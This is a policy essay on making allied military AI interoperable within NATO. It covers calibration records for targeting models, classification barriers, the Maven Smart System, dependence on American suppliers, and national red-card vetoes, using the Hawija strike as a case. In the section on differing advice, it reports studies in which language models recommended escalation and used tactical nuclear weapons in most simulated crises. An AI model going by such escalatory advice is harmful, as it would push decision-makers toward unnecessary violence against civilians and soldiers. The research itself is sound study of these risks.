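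NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation* dates two further measures to October 2022. The first is a plan for autonomous systems. In its public summary, NATO wants allies to deploy interoperable "systems of systems", manage different levels of autonomy, exercise regularly with the newest equipment and share an understanding of what autonomous systems are. Without that shared understanding, if one army calls a drone autonomous because it steers itself, and another uses the word only for a drone that picks its own targets, their staffs may approve a joint plan without noticing that they have approved different things. On lethal autonomous weapons, NATO follows guiding principles that the parties to a UN weapons convention endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that the law of war applies fully to such weapons but leave governments to interpret it.

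The second measure was the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member may name one representative. In February 2023 the board began writing a certification standard that would turn the six principles into concrete checks. NATO (2023) expected the standard by the end of that year. NATO does not appear to have announced that it is finished, and in the board's published terms of reference the standard is still to be followed "once issued".

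Finishing the standard would help less than its name suggests. The terms describe a process standard, which covers the steps developers take but doesn't set how accurate the product must be. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it, but member countries can choose whether to use the board's tools. Both models in Lynch's scenario are national, so the standard might not cover either of them.

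More detailed work may come from a planned NATO centre for defence AI in Rennes, France. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reports that the centre is due to open in 2027 and that the United States initially resisted it.

### What one report would have to carry

Lynch listed the questions a recipient should be able to answer about a report: whose model produced it, what data the model was trained on, what assumptions were documented, and how much confidence the report carries for what use. The answers might help in a hypothetical case where Ally A's model reports twelve tanks in a satellite image of a wood, with a confidence of 0.90, and Ally B's model reports none in an image taken the same morning. Ally A attaches the following record to its report.

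| Field | Ally A's entry | What a receiving ally learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, responsible agency, and whether an analyst checked the result | Whether two reports come from the same software, and whom to call |
| Training data | Satellite images from 2019 to 2025, mostly summer; self-propelled guns labelled as tanks | Ally A's "tank" covers more than Ally B's |
| Known limits | Weaker under trees and in snow; never tested against decoys | The wood is a difficult case for this model |
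| Calibration evidence | Of detections scored near 0.90, 182 of 200 were right in open country and 26 of 40 under trees | The score means about 0.91 in the open and 0.65 in a wood |
| Last update | Model retrained in January; image taken on 3 May at 06:40 | The model has not learned from anything the enemy changed since January |
| Permitted use | Warning, and directing other sensors; no strike without a second source; NATO members only | What Ally A will and will not stand behind |

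The record shows the commander that the contradiction may be only a difference in labels, because Ally B's model could have found the same vehicles and reported them as artillery. It also shows that the confidence of 0.90 is too high for this place. Under trees the model was right in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 80%. A sensible commander would therefore send a drone to look.

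Documentation can also remove a disagreement about whether to fire, without either government having to change its rule. If the two allies' thresholds were again 0.80 and 0.95, they would disagree at 0.90, but both would hold back at 0.65.

The model's name and the date are easy to supply, but they do little to help the commander judge whether the report is right. The calibration results are the most useful field, and they take the most work because someone has to find out what was really under the trees. They also have to cover the conditions in question, since a single average over all 240 cases would have been 87%, close enough to 0.90 to hide the problem.

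The record's format also matters. An analyst can read "weaker under trees" and apply it, but software on a drone needs that limit as a condition it can test, such as a level of tree cover above which it must treat the score differently. Lynch asked for common metadata, the structured descriptions that accompany data, and for interfaces that let each new partner join without engineers having to build a new custom connection. Without those, the record would help almost no one except headquarters staff with time to read it.

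### Signing up and complying

A government can adopt a standard without meeting it. *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a 2024 CSIS paper by Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan, says that NATO has no means of enforcing AI standards. The paper adds that each of the six principles still needs detailed guidance, which members will find hard to write because they differ in their ethical views, threat assessments and infrastructure.

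Some allies may also lack the means to comply. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) describes military AI adoption among NATO's European members as uneven, and Lynch said that some countries already process imagery with AI while others are only starting to consider basic questions about its use. A small agency that buys a model from a company might not know what data went into it. Its staff could fill in every field honestly and still produce an entry that gives an ally no useful information, such as "tested nationally, results satisfactory".

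Supporters of standards can reply that a coalition can make compliance a condition of use, without punishing anyone. A headquarters cannot order a government to document its model, but it can decide how much weight to give a report that arrives without calibration evidence. Marking such reports as undocumented and barring them from use in targeting seems better than refusing them altogether, because one of them might be the only warning of an attack. Countries that want their intelligence to be given full weight would then have a reason to provide the documentation.

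The reply is persuasive for missing entries but less so for false or flattering ones. To catch those, allies would have to test one another's models or let a body they all trust do it. The network of test centres envisaged in the revised strategy could do this work. Reynolds and Atalan warn against relying on a single test for all models, which they expect to fail because no master dataset measures how well a model performs in general. A centre would need separate tests for tasks such as finding vehicles in woods or ships in harbours, and it would have to repeat them after each major update.

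Allies could also end up with too many standards. Most of NATO's European members also belong to the European Union, which is developing its own defence AI rules and tests. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the greatest danger is "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two efforts diverge until they hurt allied readiness in a crisis. A model with complete EU paperwork might then lack what a NATO headquarters requires. NATO has said it will work with international standards bodies to keep military and civilian rules consistent, but that alone does not align its tests with the EU's.

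### Secrecy

Standards for sharing help only if countries are allowed to share. Adm. Pierre Vandier, who leads Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance, reportedly said in November 2026 that outdated security policies were holding back NATO's use of AI by limiting the exchange of classified information. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) attributes the remarks to the outlet Rapporteur. Sputnik is Russian state media and has an obvious interest in NATO's difficulties, and its short item paraphrases Vandier without quoting him.

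Better sources support the main point. Lynch spoke of delivering intelligence "across 32 national classification systems" and across legal and contractual frameworks that mostly predate the technology. Vandier's own command, NATO Allied Command Transformation, has written that AI tools cannot reach their full potential without accessible, shareable data.

Documentation has the same problem, because the most useful fields are also the most sensitive. Allies need the record for Ally A's model to know that they should be careful about its results in woods, but an enemy who saw the record would know to park there. A list of training images can reveal which places a country watches, and the date of the last update shows how long a new kind of camouflage is likely to work. An agency that shares its reports freely might still refuse to share the table above.

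Allies could get round this by exchanging test results without the underlying data. An ally could run its model at a shared test centre, on images that the centre holds, and release only the scores for each kind of terrain. Shared simulators could also help. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study of autonomous systems in the US military, recommends common simulation tools because they push separate teams towards compatible designs even without direct coordination. Simulated landscapes reveal less than real reconnaissance images, but a model that does well in simulation may do badly on real terrain.

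The other way is to change the rules. Lynch called for new data-use policies, classification guides and rules on what allies may release to one another, which he described as "unglamorous work". Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) urges European members to champion an approach that covers the whole alliance. Some restrictions are probably outdated, written before anyone wanted to feed images to software in bulk. Others protect sources that a government has good reason to hide, and it will not expose them just because the rules are updated. The new marketplace avoids this difficulty for commercial images, but a national model's analysis of those images may still be secret.

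### When both allies read the same number

Suppose the secrecy problem is solved and Ally A's next report concerns vehicles in open country, where its score of 0.90 is well calibrated. Both governments accept the figure, but their thresholds differ, so they still reach opposite decisions. A better record cannot resolve this, because the remaining disagreement is about acceptable risk.

Lynch's request for agreed confidence thresholds could mean two things. Allies might agree on the confidence required to report a vehicle as "confirmed". That is a question of vocabulary, which NATO has long experience of settling. They might also agree on the confidence required before a force may attack. That would be a common rule on the use of force, which governments that insist on national caveats are unlikely to accept as part of a data standard. Keeping the two thresholds separate would let allies adopt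 the first without waiting for the second. It would also prevent one country's software from treating another's "confirmed" as permission to fire.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *One more challenge to EU unity?* presents a paper from Finabel, an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies. It similarly criticises existing frameworks for covering data protection, connections and communication but overlooking whether the systems reach compatible decisions. The paper concentrates on decision-support systems that apply fixed, understandable rules instead of statistical weights. For those at least, documentation could go further than Lynch's list, because a country could share the decision rule itself, and an ally could read it and predict what the system would recommend. But the rule would still be a national one, and it might well be secret.

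The CNAS study, which covers a single country's forces, proposes standardising behaviour as well as messages. It opens with a fictional case set in 2035, in which a commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers towards a suspected tank. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. The drones can exchange their classifications, but jamming cuts them off from any human, and their batteries are running low. Full documentation of both models might not help, because a drone with an excellent record could still be wrong this time.

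CNAS wants autonomous systems to have an equivalent of the procedures that human operators learn, covering how machines should stay out of one another's way and line of fire. For the two drones, such a standard might require the attack to stop if either drone's model confidently identifies the target as friendly. Allies could agree to that more easily than to a common threshold, because every government wants to avoid killing its own side's soldiers. But the rule would let more enemy tanks escape, and an enemy who learned to make a tank look friendly to just one of the models could protect it from both drones. Governments would again have to decide how much of that risk to accept, and the two in this example might decide differently.

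## The case for one shared system, and the case against depending on it

Allies could avoid much of this documentation by using the same software. If officers from two countries looked at one map, fed by the same sensors and labelled by the same model, they would have no contradictory reports to reconcile. NATO has come closest to this with its version of the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir also supplies to the Pentagon.

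One argument for a shared platform is that it needs fewer connections. If each of NATO's 32 members connected its own system separately to every other, the alliance would need 32 × 31 / 2, or 496, connections, each with its own translation of terms and formats. A shared platform would need 32, but so would a common message format, so this is as much a reason to adopt standards as to adopt Maven. A shared platform also lets every headquarters receive a retrained model at the same time, so that a score of 0.90 means the same thing in Belgium as in Virginia, and staff have only one interface to learn.

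Supporters add that a platform is quicker to improve than a standard. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, the US Army officer who leads on AI in NATO's Maven team, says Federated Mission Networking has progressed slowly over a decade, while his team reaches its milestones in days or weeks. His team still works towards NATO standardisation agreements, so he does not treat the platform as a replacement for standards.

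### From sensor to strike order

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how the US version works from public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir documents. Maven first gathers data. The installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models then search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check these labels.

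A user who selects a target can see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an algorithm can rank the options. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists further tools on the platform, including some that help estimate collateral damage, the harm a strike may do to civilians and their property.

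Language models add another layer that lets staff ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. One Maven feature uses a language model to search the rules on which intelligence the United States may release to foreign partners, and can then automatically send them approved products. An error in that feature could withhold a warning from allies or expose a secret.

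The gains in speed appear large. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a US Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people compared with the 2003 cell's more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

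These figures measure output and give little indication of whether the targets were right. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said humans always make the final decision to shoot. RUSI's researchers say the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

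### What NATO bought and who uses it

NATO's technology agency completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven AI system on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO had set out its requirements. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) identifies the customer as Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. The system is intended to combine intelligence, help with targeting and planning, and speed up decisions. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

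Maven spread quickly through NATO's headquarters. By March 2026 it was running at the supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a subordinate one in the Netherlands, with Norfolk, Virginia, due to follow that spring. Vice Adm. James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do. In June it reached full technical operational capability, and NATO's security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. It now has more than 10,000 users. Its uses include tracking Russian forces, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times.

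All this gives NATO's commanders a common picture, but the forces they would command belong to member countries, which choose their own software. Several European militaries use Maven. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the contract's value at $300 million. Germany and France have declined to adopt Maven for their own forces. France planned to test its own AI command system in a NATO exercise in June (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

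InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the German company Helsing introduced a rival system called Clarity in November and offered to deliver an early version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania. If Germany accepts, a brigade that would probably be among the first to fight Russia would use a different system from the one used by neighboring Poland and the NATO headquarters above it. The allies would then need the standards and documentation that a shared platform was supposed to make unnecessary.

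### Would different advisers give different advice?

Maven's critics can ask whether that difference would matter. If all capable models gave much the same advice, allies could each buy their own model and still reach the same decisions. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, but not in allied headquarters.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues compared seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Two allies using different models from this list could easily have received different advice about the same crisis.

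The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This is a problem for the shared-system argument, because one model can give different advice depending on which country it is advising. However, the reported difference is between Western powers and their rivals, and it may not appear between allies. NATO could easily check by giving its own models the same scenario 32 times, once for each member country, and changing only the country's name.

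The same model can also give different advice depending on the situation described to it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way completely. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated when there was a deadline. If two allied staffs consult the same model about a border incident and only one mentions that its government must decide by dawn, they may get different advice for that reason alone.

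The wording of a question can change a language model's military advice, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth repeatedly asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for open-ended recommendations in a military crisis, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. All five models were inconsistent, and some pairs of answers from a single model had almost nothing in common. The researchers then turned off the randomness in how the models choose words and rephrased the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rephrasing could change the advice more than randomness had.

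An earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary countries, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

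Newer versions have replaced every model in these four experiments, including Payne's. None of the experiments included officers who could question the advice, and playing a head of state is a different task from advising a staff. The rankings of models are therefore probably useless now. But the experiments also found that advice depends on the model, the deadline and the wording, which is a good reason to test any current model for the same weaknesses before relying on it.

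The premise that different models can advise allies differently is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Maven's supporters might like. A single model can also give different advice to two staffs that consult it separately. To get consistent advice, the staffs would have to share the question and the answer as well as the software.

The Maven name also doesn't guarantee that two systems use the same AI model. The Joint Warfare Centre says NATO's version can work with any model, and gives those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as examples. The US version relied on Anthropic's Claude for its language features, according to CSIS. Two American officers, one at the Pentagon and one at NATO, may therefore both have used Maven but received advice from different models.

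### The same mistake in every headquarters

A single model would remove many disagreements, including some that would have exposed an error. Suppose three allied headquarters examine an image of a decoy missile launcher, and each one's model has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a real one. If they share one model, the chance that all three are fooled is 10%. If they use three models whose errors are independent, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

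Real models are somewhere in between, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The middle column below assumes that the three models succeed or fail together 60% of the time and err independently otherwise. The chance that all three are fooled is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 6%.

| Outcome | One shared model | Three models, partly shared errors | Three models, independent errors |
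|---|---|---|---|
| All three headquarters fooled | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |
| One or two fooled, so reports conflict | 0% | 10.8% | 27% |
| None fooled | 90% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

With a shared model, the commander never receives conflicting reports, but one time in ten every report contains the same error. Independent models produce conflicting reports 27% of the time, and the commander then knows that at least one report is wrong. Missile defence may not leave time to investigate the conflict, so a shared model could be the better choice there. Separate models are safer for a strike that can wait an hour, although the middle column shows that buying from three companies may prevent less than half of the shared errors.

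An enemy would also have reason to prefer that the allies share a model. If it learns how to paint a decoy so that the model classifies it as real, it can fool every headquarters that relies on that model. A software flaw that lets an intruder in can likewise expose all of them.

Old or faulty data can do the same damage without an enemy. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to Iran. Chatham House notes that the Washington Post reported the school was on a US target list. Nobody has confirmed whether AI helped plan the strike. RUSI's researchers say the apparent cause was faulty historical data, which they regard as a human error. That error was in one country's files, but on a common platform an outdated entry could reach every ally's planners at once, and each might take its presence on the others' screens as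 confirmation. However, more people could also notice that the building was a school, and one correction would fix the entry for everyone.

### Who can take it away?

European governments worry most about losing access. In October 2026, Ukraine reported new limits on its use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

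Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, responded that Maven has "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off. His claim is more plausible for Maven than for a satellite service such as Starshield. SpaceX can stop Starshield from working by changing a setting on its own network, whereas NATO runs Maven in its own data centre. Col. Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven team, told AFCEA that NATO owns its data and controls all updates, which he calls "full sovereignty".

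But controlling updates only lets NATO refuse them. NATO cannot write new ones if Palantir stops supplying them, and a targeting system that nobody adapts to new enemy equipment gets worse every month. Because the decline would be gradual, NATO would probably have time to find a replacement, which it would not have after a sudden cut-off like the one in Ukraine.

Germany has a different objection. In April the head of its cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he found it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley answered that customers can run the software without Palantir staff, and that any staff who do help would be citizens of the customer's country with security clearance.

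Allies' access to the most advanced models is less secure than their access to Maven, because the models' developers and the US government can decide who gets them. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the dispute over access before the July meeting in Ankara. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. American policy swung between export controls and wider access for allies. Only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first, and European institutions openly demanded access. A country without such a model could fall behind in fixing flaws that an ally had already found.

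By November, OpenAI was supplying NATO itself. The company's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models through NATO's technology agency. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that software maintainers confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged flaws they assessed, though this excludes any flaws they did not assess. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tools were also part of Crossed Swords, an exercise in Estonia that trains people for offensive cyber operations.

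The arrangement partly addresses the July complaint, because NATO's institutions can now use such models together. It also makes the alliance more dependent on an American company, and the more work NATO gives the models, the more a cut-off would hurt.

### Building a European alternative

The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues in its November brief that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. One of its reasons concerns values. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow principles both sides had agreed on. That assumption becomes risky if American policy changes after delivery, because a buyer may then receive an update designed for rules its own government rejects.

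In July, France and Germany declared that they would develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from a French system called Arcadia (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By September, German officials were worried about becoming dependent on France instead of the United States, according to internal notes seen by Politico (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*). Their worry is reasonable, because a shared system has to come from somewhere, and replacing an American supplier with a French one changes whom the other countries depend on without ending the dependence.

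Europe's alternatives are not ready either. InternetUA reports that a French procurement official expects a usable version of Arcadia by mid-2027, while *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) gives the end of that year as the earliest date for service. Germany's shortlist excludes Palantir. A source told Reuters that none of the candidates matches Palantir's software, but that they should meet about 80% of the German military's needs within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir products and plans to replace them with European ones within two years.

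*Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the risk he points to is real. A country that had given up a working system for an unfinished one might regret it if war came in 2027. Keeping the American system carries a different risk, which is that the supplier's government could use the software as leverage during a war, when nobody has time to switch. Keeping Maven while paying for an alternative covers both risks, but it costs twice as much and leaves the allies with two systems to connect.

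### The supplier's rules

AI companies also restrict what customers may do with their models, which adds another value specification on top of the rules that governments write. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much these company restrictions can matter.

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where they ran inside Maven. Its contract restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.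 When CSIS described the dispute, Anthropic was challenging the label in court with mixed results.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon considered the law and the government's own policy sufficient. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic's limit on weapons therefore rests on a technical judgement, and the company might drop it once it thinks its models are reliable enough.

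Suppose Ally A's government would let a drone choose its own targets from an approved list, while Ally B's requires a person to approve every attack. Both allies build their drones around one company's model, and the company forbids fully autonomous weapons. The two allies' drones then behave alike, although Ally A's government never chose that rule. If the company later decides its models are reliable enough and lifts the ban, the drones will start to behave differently from each other, even though neither government has changed its policy.

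A supplier can restrict the use of its model through a contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. A contract binds the buyer, but it does not stop an officer who has never read it. If the restriction is trained into the model, the officer may not learn of it until the model refuses a request. In a coalition, two allies' staffs might make the same request and get a plan from one model and a refusal from the other, because their suppliers set different restrictions. Allies who share documentation about their models should therefore include each supplier's restrictions and the date they last changed.

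AI companies have withdrawn from military work and changed their terms of use. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir took its place. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies. Downloadable models such as Llama offer some protection, because the supplier cannot switch off a copy that NATO already holds.

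Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, drew a similar lesson from the dispute. He said that adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work, and that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". If the US military considers it unsafe to rely on one American company, its allies have at least as much reason to think so. But a replacement model may give different advice, so when the model under a shared platform changes, users should test the platform as they would a new system.

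### National settings on a shared platform

A shared platform could also let each country apply its own rules, as NATO's Maven already does for data. If a country supplies an image and marks it "not for targeting", Lubecke explains, the system can attach a tag that keeps the image out of the targeting screens. The country keeps control over how its image is used, and this probably works better than when it depended on officers reading the label and remembering the restriction.

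The tag can still affect an ally's decision. Suppose Maven starts from even odds that a vehicle is a missile launcher, and three independent images each triple the odds, giving 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.964. If the country that supplied one of the images has barred its use for targeting, the remaining two give 9 to 1, or 0.90. An ally whose threshold for firing is 0.95 would attack with all three images but hold fire with two. A third country's rule about its images would then decide whether the ally attacks, even though that country has no opinion about this strike. The officer looking at the targeting screen may not know that an image is missing.

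Summaries create a harder problem. A language model might read the restricted image along with twenty other documents and write that launchers are probably hiding in a certain wood. The restriction fails unless its tag carries over to that sentence, but if it does, one restricted image can keep a whole report out of the targeting process, and the common picture shrinks as more documents draw on restricted material. Lubecke says NATO cryptographically binds the restrictions to each piece of data. This protects the image but does not settle how to treat a new text based on it.

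Letting each country choose its own settings for the use of force would bring back the original conflict. If Maven let each country set its own threshold, a contact scored at 0.90 would be a valid target on the permissive ally's screen but not on the strict ally's. The platform would still help, because both officers would see the same score and evidence, and the software could mark reports that drew on the same source. But it would not resolve the two governments' disagreement about risk.

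Someone also has to choose the default settings for countries that have not chosen their own. A large ally will have lawyers and engineers to examine each default, but a small ally may accept whatever comes with the software, and much of Maven comes from an American programme. In the public demonstrations, Maven compares weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. A ranking based only on those factors could put a jet first even though its government would refuse the mission. NATO would do better to leave the thresholds blank and require each government to enter its own, so that each government at least knows the setting exists.

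The platform also needs a rule for conflicting settings. If the strictest setting applied to everyone, any member could stop the alliance from acting by entering a high enough threshold. If each country's settings applied only to its own weapons, a more permissive ally could strike whenever it had a weapon in range, perhaps using images from a country that would have refused. The second rule is closer to how coalitions already assign missions, and governments are more likely to accept it. It works only if the software can identify whose weapon, data and territory each strike involves, and if a person from each of those countries has time to review the strike.

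## The case for human command and national vetoes

A coalition can operate without common rules on the use of force if each government approves the strikes its own forces carry out. Shared software can find and rank targets for all members, while an officer from each country decides whether that country will attack. If the software scores a contact at 0.90, the permissive ally from the earlier example can accept the mission and the strict ally can decline it, without either having to change its threshold or persuade the other.

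Supporters of this third remedy can point to decades of practice. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025), a letter from the Dutch defence minister to parliament, reports that between 12 and 15 countries initially took part in the US-led air campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch defence staff, describes how the coalition offered its members the targets on a priority list, and how each country's red card holder could ask for more intelligence before accepting one. Red card holders took orders from their own governments, so the coalition's commander could not overrule them.

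An officer can also look for a better way to carry out a strike, while a numerical threshold can only accept or reject the target as proposed. Before the Dutch bombed Hawija in 2015, their red card holders asked to move the attack from 21:00 to just before midnight, when fewer civilians would be on the streets.

### Why the law favours national approval

A state answers for what its own forces do, even when an ally chose the target. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how to conduct attacks, allows an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage, and planners must take all feasible precautions. The treaty puts no numbers on "excessive" or "feasible", so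 two governments can apply these terms honestly to the same strike and disagree.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires each member to review new weapons and new means or methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the rules that bind that state, so an ally's review cannot replace it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. A European ally that has accepted more treaties might therefore reject a drone that the United States has approved, or approve it only with extra restrictions.

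AI complicates these reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. A retrained model may also behave differently from the one the lawyers examined, so a government that installs every update automatically may be using a system it has never reviewed.

Another legal reason is that a state can share responsibility for an ally's unlawful act. Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it does so if it knowingly assists and the act would also have been unlawful for it to commit. A reconnaissance image or a tanker aircraft could count as assistance. A government that worries about this needs control over its data and tankers as well as its bombers, because a red card that covers only its jets would not stop its drone from sending pictures straight to an ally's weapon.

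Lawyers dispute how much the assisting state must know, and whether it must also intend to help with the unlawful part. Requiring knowledge can discourage governments from asking questions, because a government that never asks how its ally chose a target may find it easier to deny knowledge later. National approval counteracts this only if the government expects its officers to ask.

### Who decides on the eastern flank?

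NATO's plans for its border with Russia and Belarus divide work between machines and people in the same way. Brig. Gen. Thomas Lowin, a German officer at NATO's land headquarters in İzmir, described them to the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* in January 2026. Sensors on the ground, in the air and in space would track an approaching force, and the allies would share the data. Armed drones, ground robots and automated air defences would then slow the attackers in a largely unmanned zone. NATO wants the network in place by the end of 2027. Lowin said that people would always be responsible for the decision to use weapons.

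This leaves open whose people would decide. Suppose a Lithuanian sensor finds an armoured column and software at a NATO headquarters proposes attacking it with a German drone. The decision could fall to a NATO commander with authority granted in advance, as in the new Baltic air defence mission, or to a German officer with a red card. Either would know about the column mainly through the network, because the zone is supposed to have few people in it who could check in person.

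Two Dutch airstrikes against ISIS show how a veto can fail when the person holding it depends on information from others. The investigations found failures of intelligence and staffing. They did not attribute either strike to AI, but similar failures could undermine a human check on an AI system's recommendation.

### Hawija: a veto that rested on trust

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where ISIS was making car bombs. A huge store of explosives blew up, levelling the surrounding industrial zone and part of a nearby residential area. At least 70 civilians died. An independent inquiry chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, usually called the Sorgdrager Commission, spent four years investigating what had gone wrong (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

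The coalition had begun work on the target in December 2014, under American leadership, half a year before the Dutch attacked it. The United States shared the underlying intelligence with its "Five Eyes" partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but other allies had to take most of it on trust. The Dutch could therefore judge only in the last stages whether the coalition had followed the right procedures.

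Both the Americans and the Dutch knew that the warehouses held explosives and that a second explosion was possible. The calculations predicted no civilian deaths because the intelligence services did not know how much explosive was there. The commission concluded that both militaries should also have known that people lived in the industrial zone, including refugees who had recently moved in. The American commander accepted the risk despite limited intelligence and the homes nearby because car bombs from such factories were killing many civilians elsewhere in Iraq.

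The Dutch were badly placed to question any of this. Their red card holder at the air operations centre in Qatar had a liaison officer to help him but no legal adviser or Dutch military intelligence officer, although the Americans had told the Dutch which specialists they expected allies to bring. The commission found that the right staff could have assessed the intelligence and the choice of weapons more carefully, but it did not conclude that they would have prevented the deaths. That caution seems right, since a lawyer could not have discovered explosives that every intelligence service had missed. An intelligence officer might still have asked how anyone had estimated the quantity of explosives and who was living next door.

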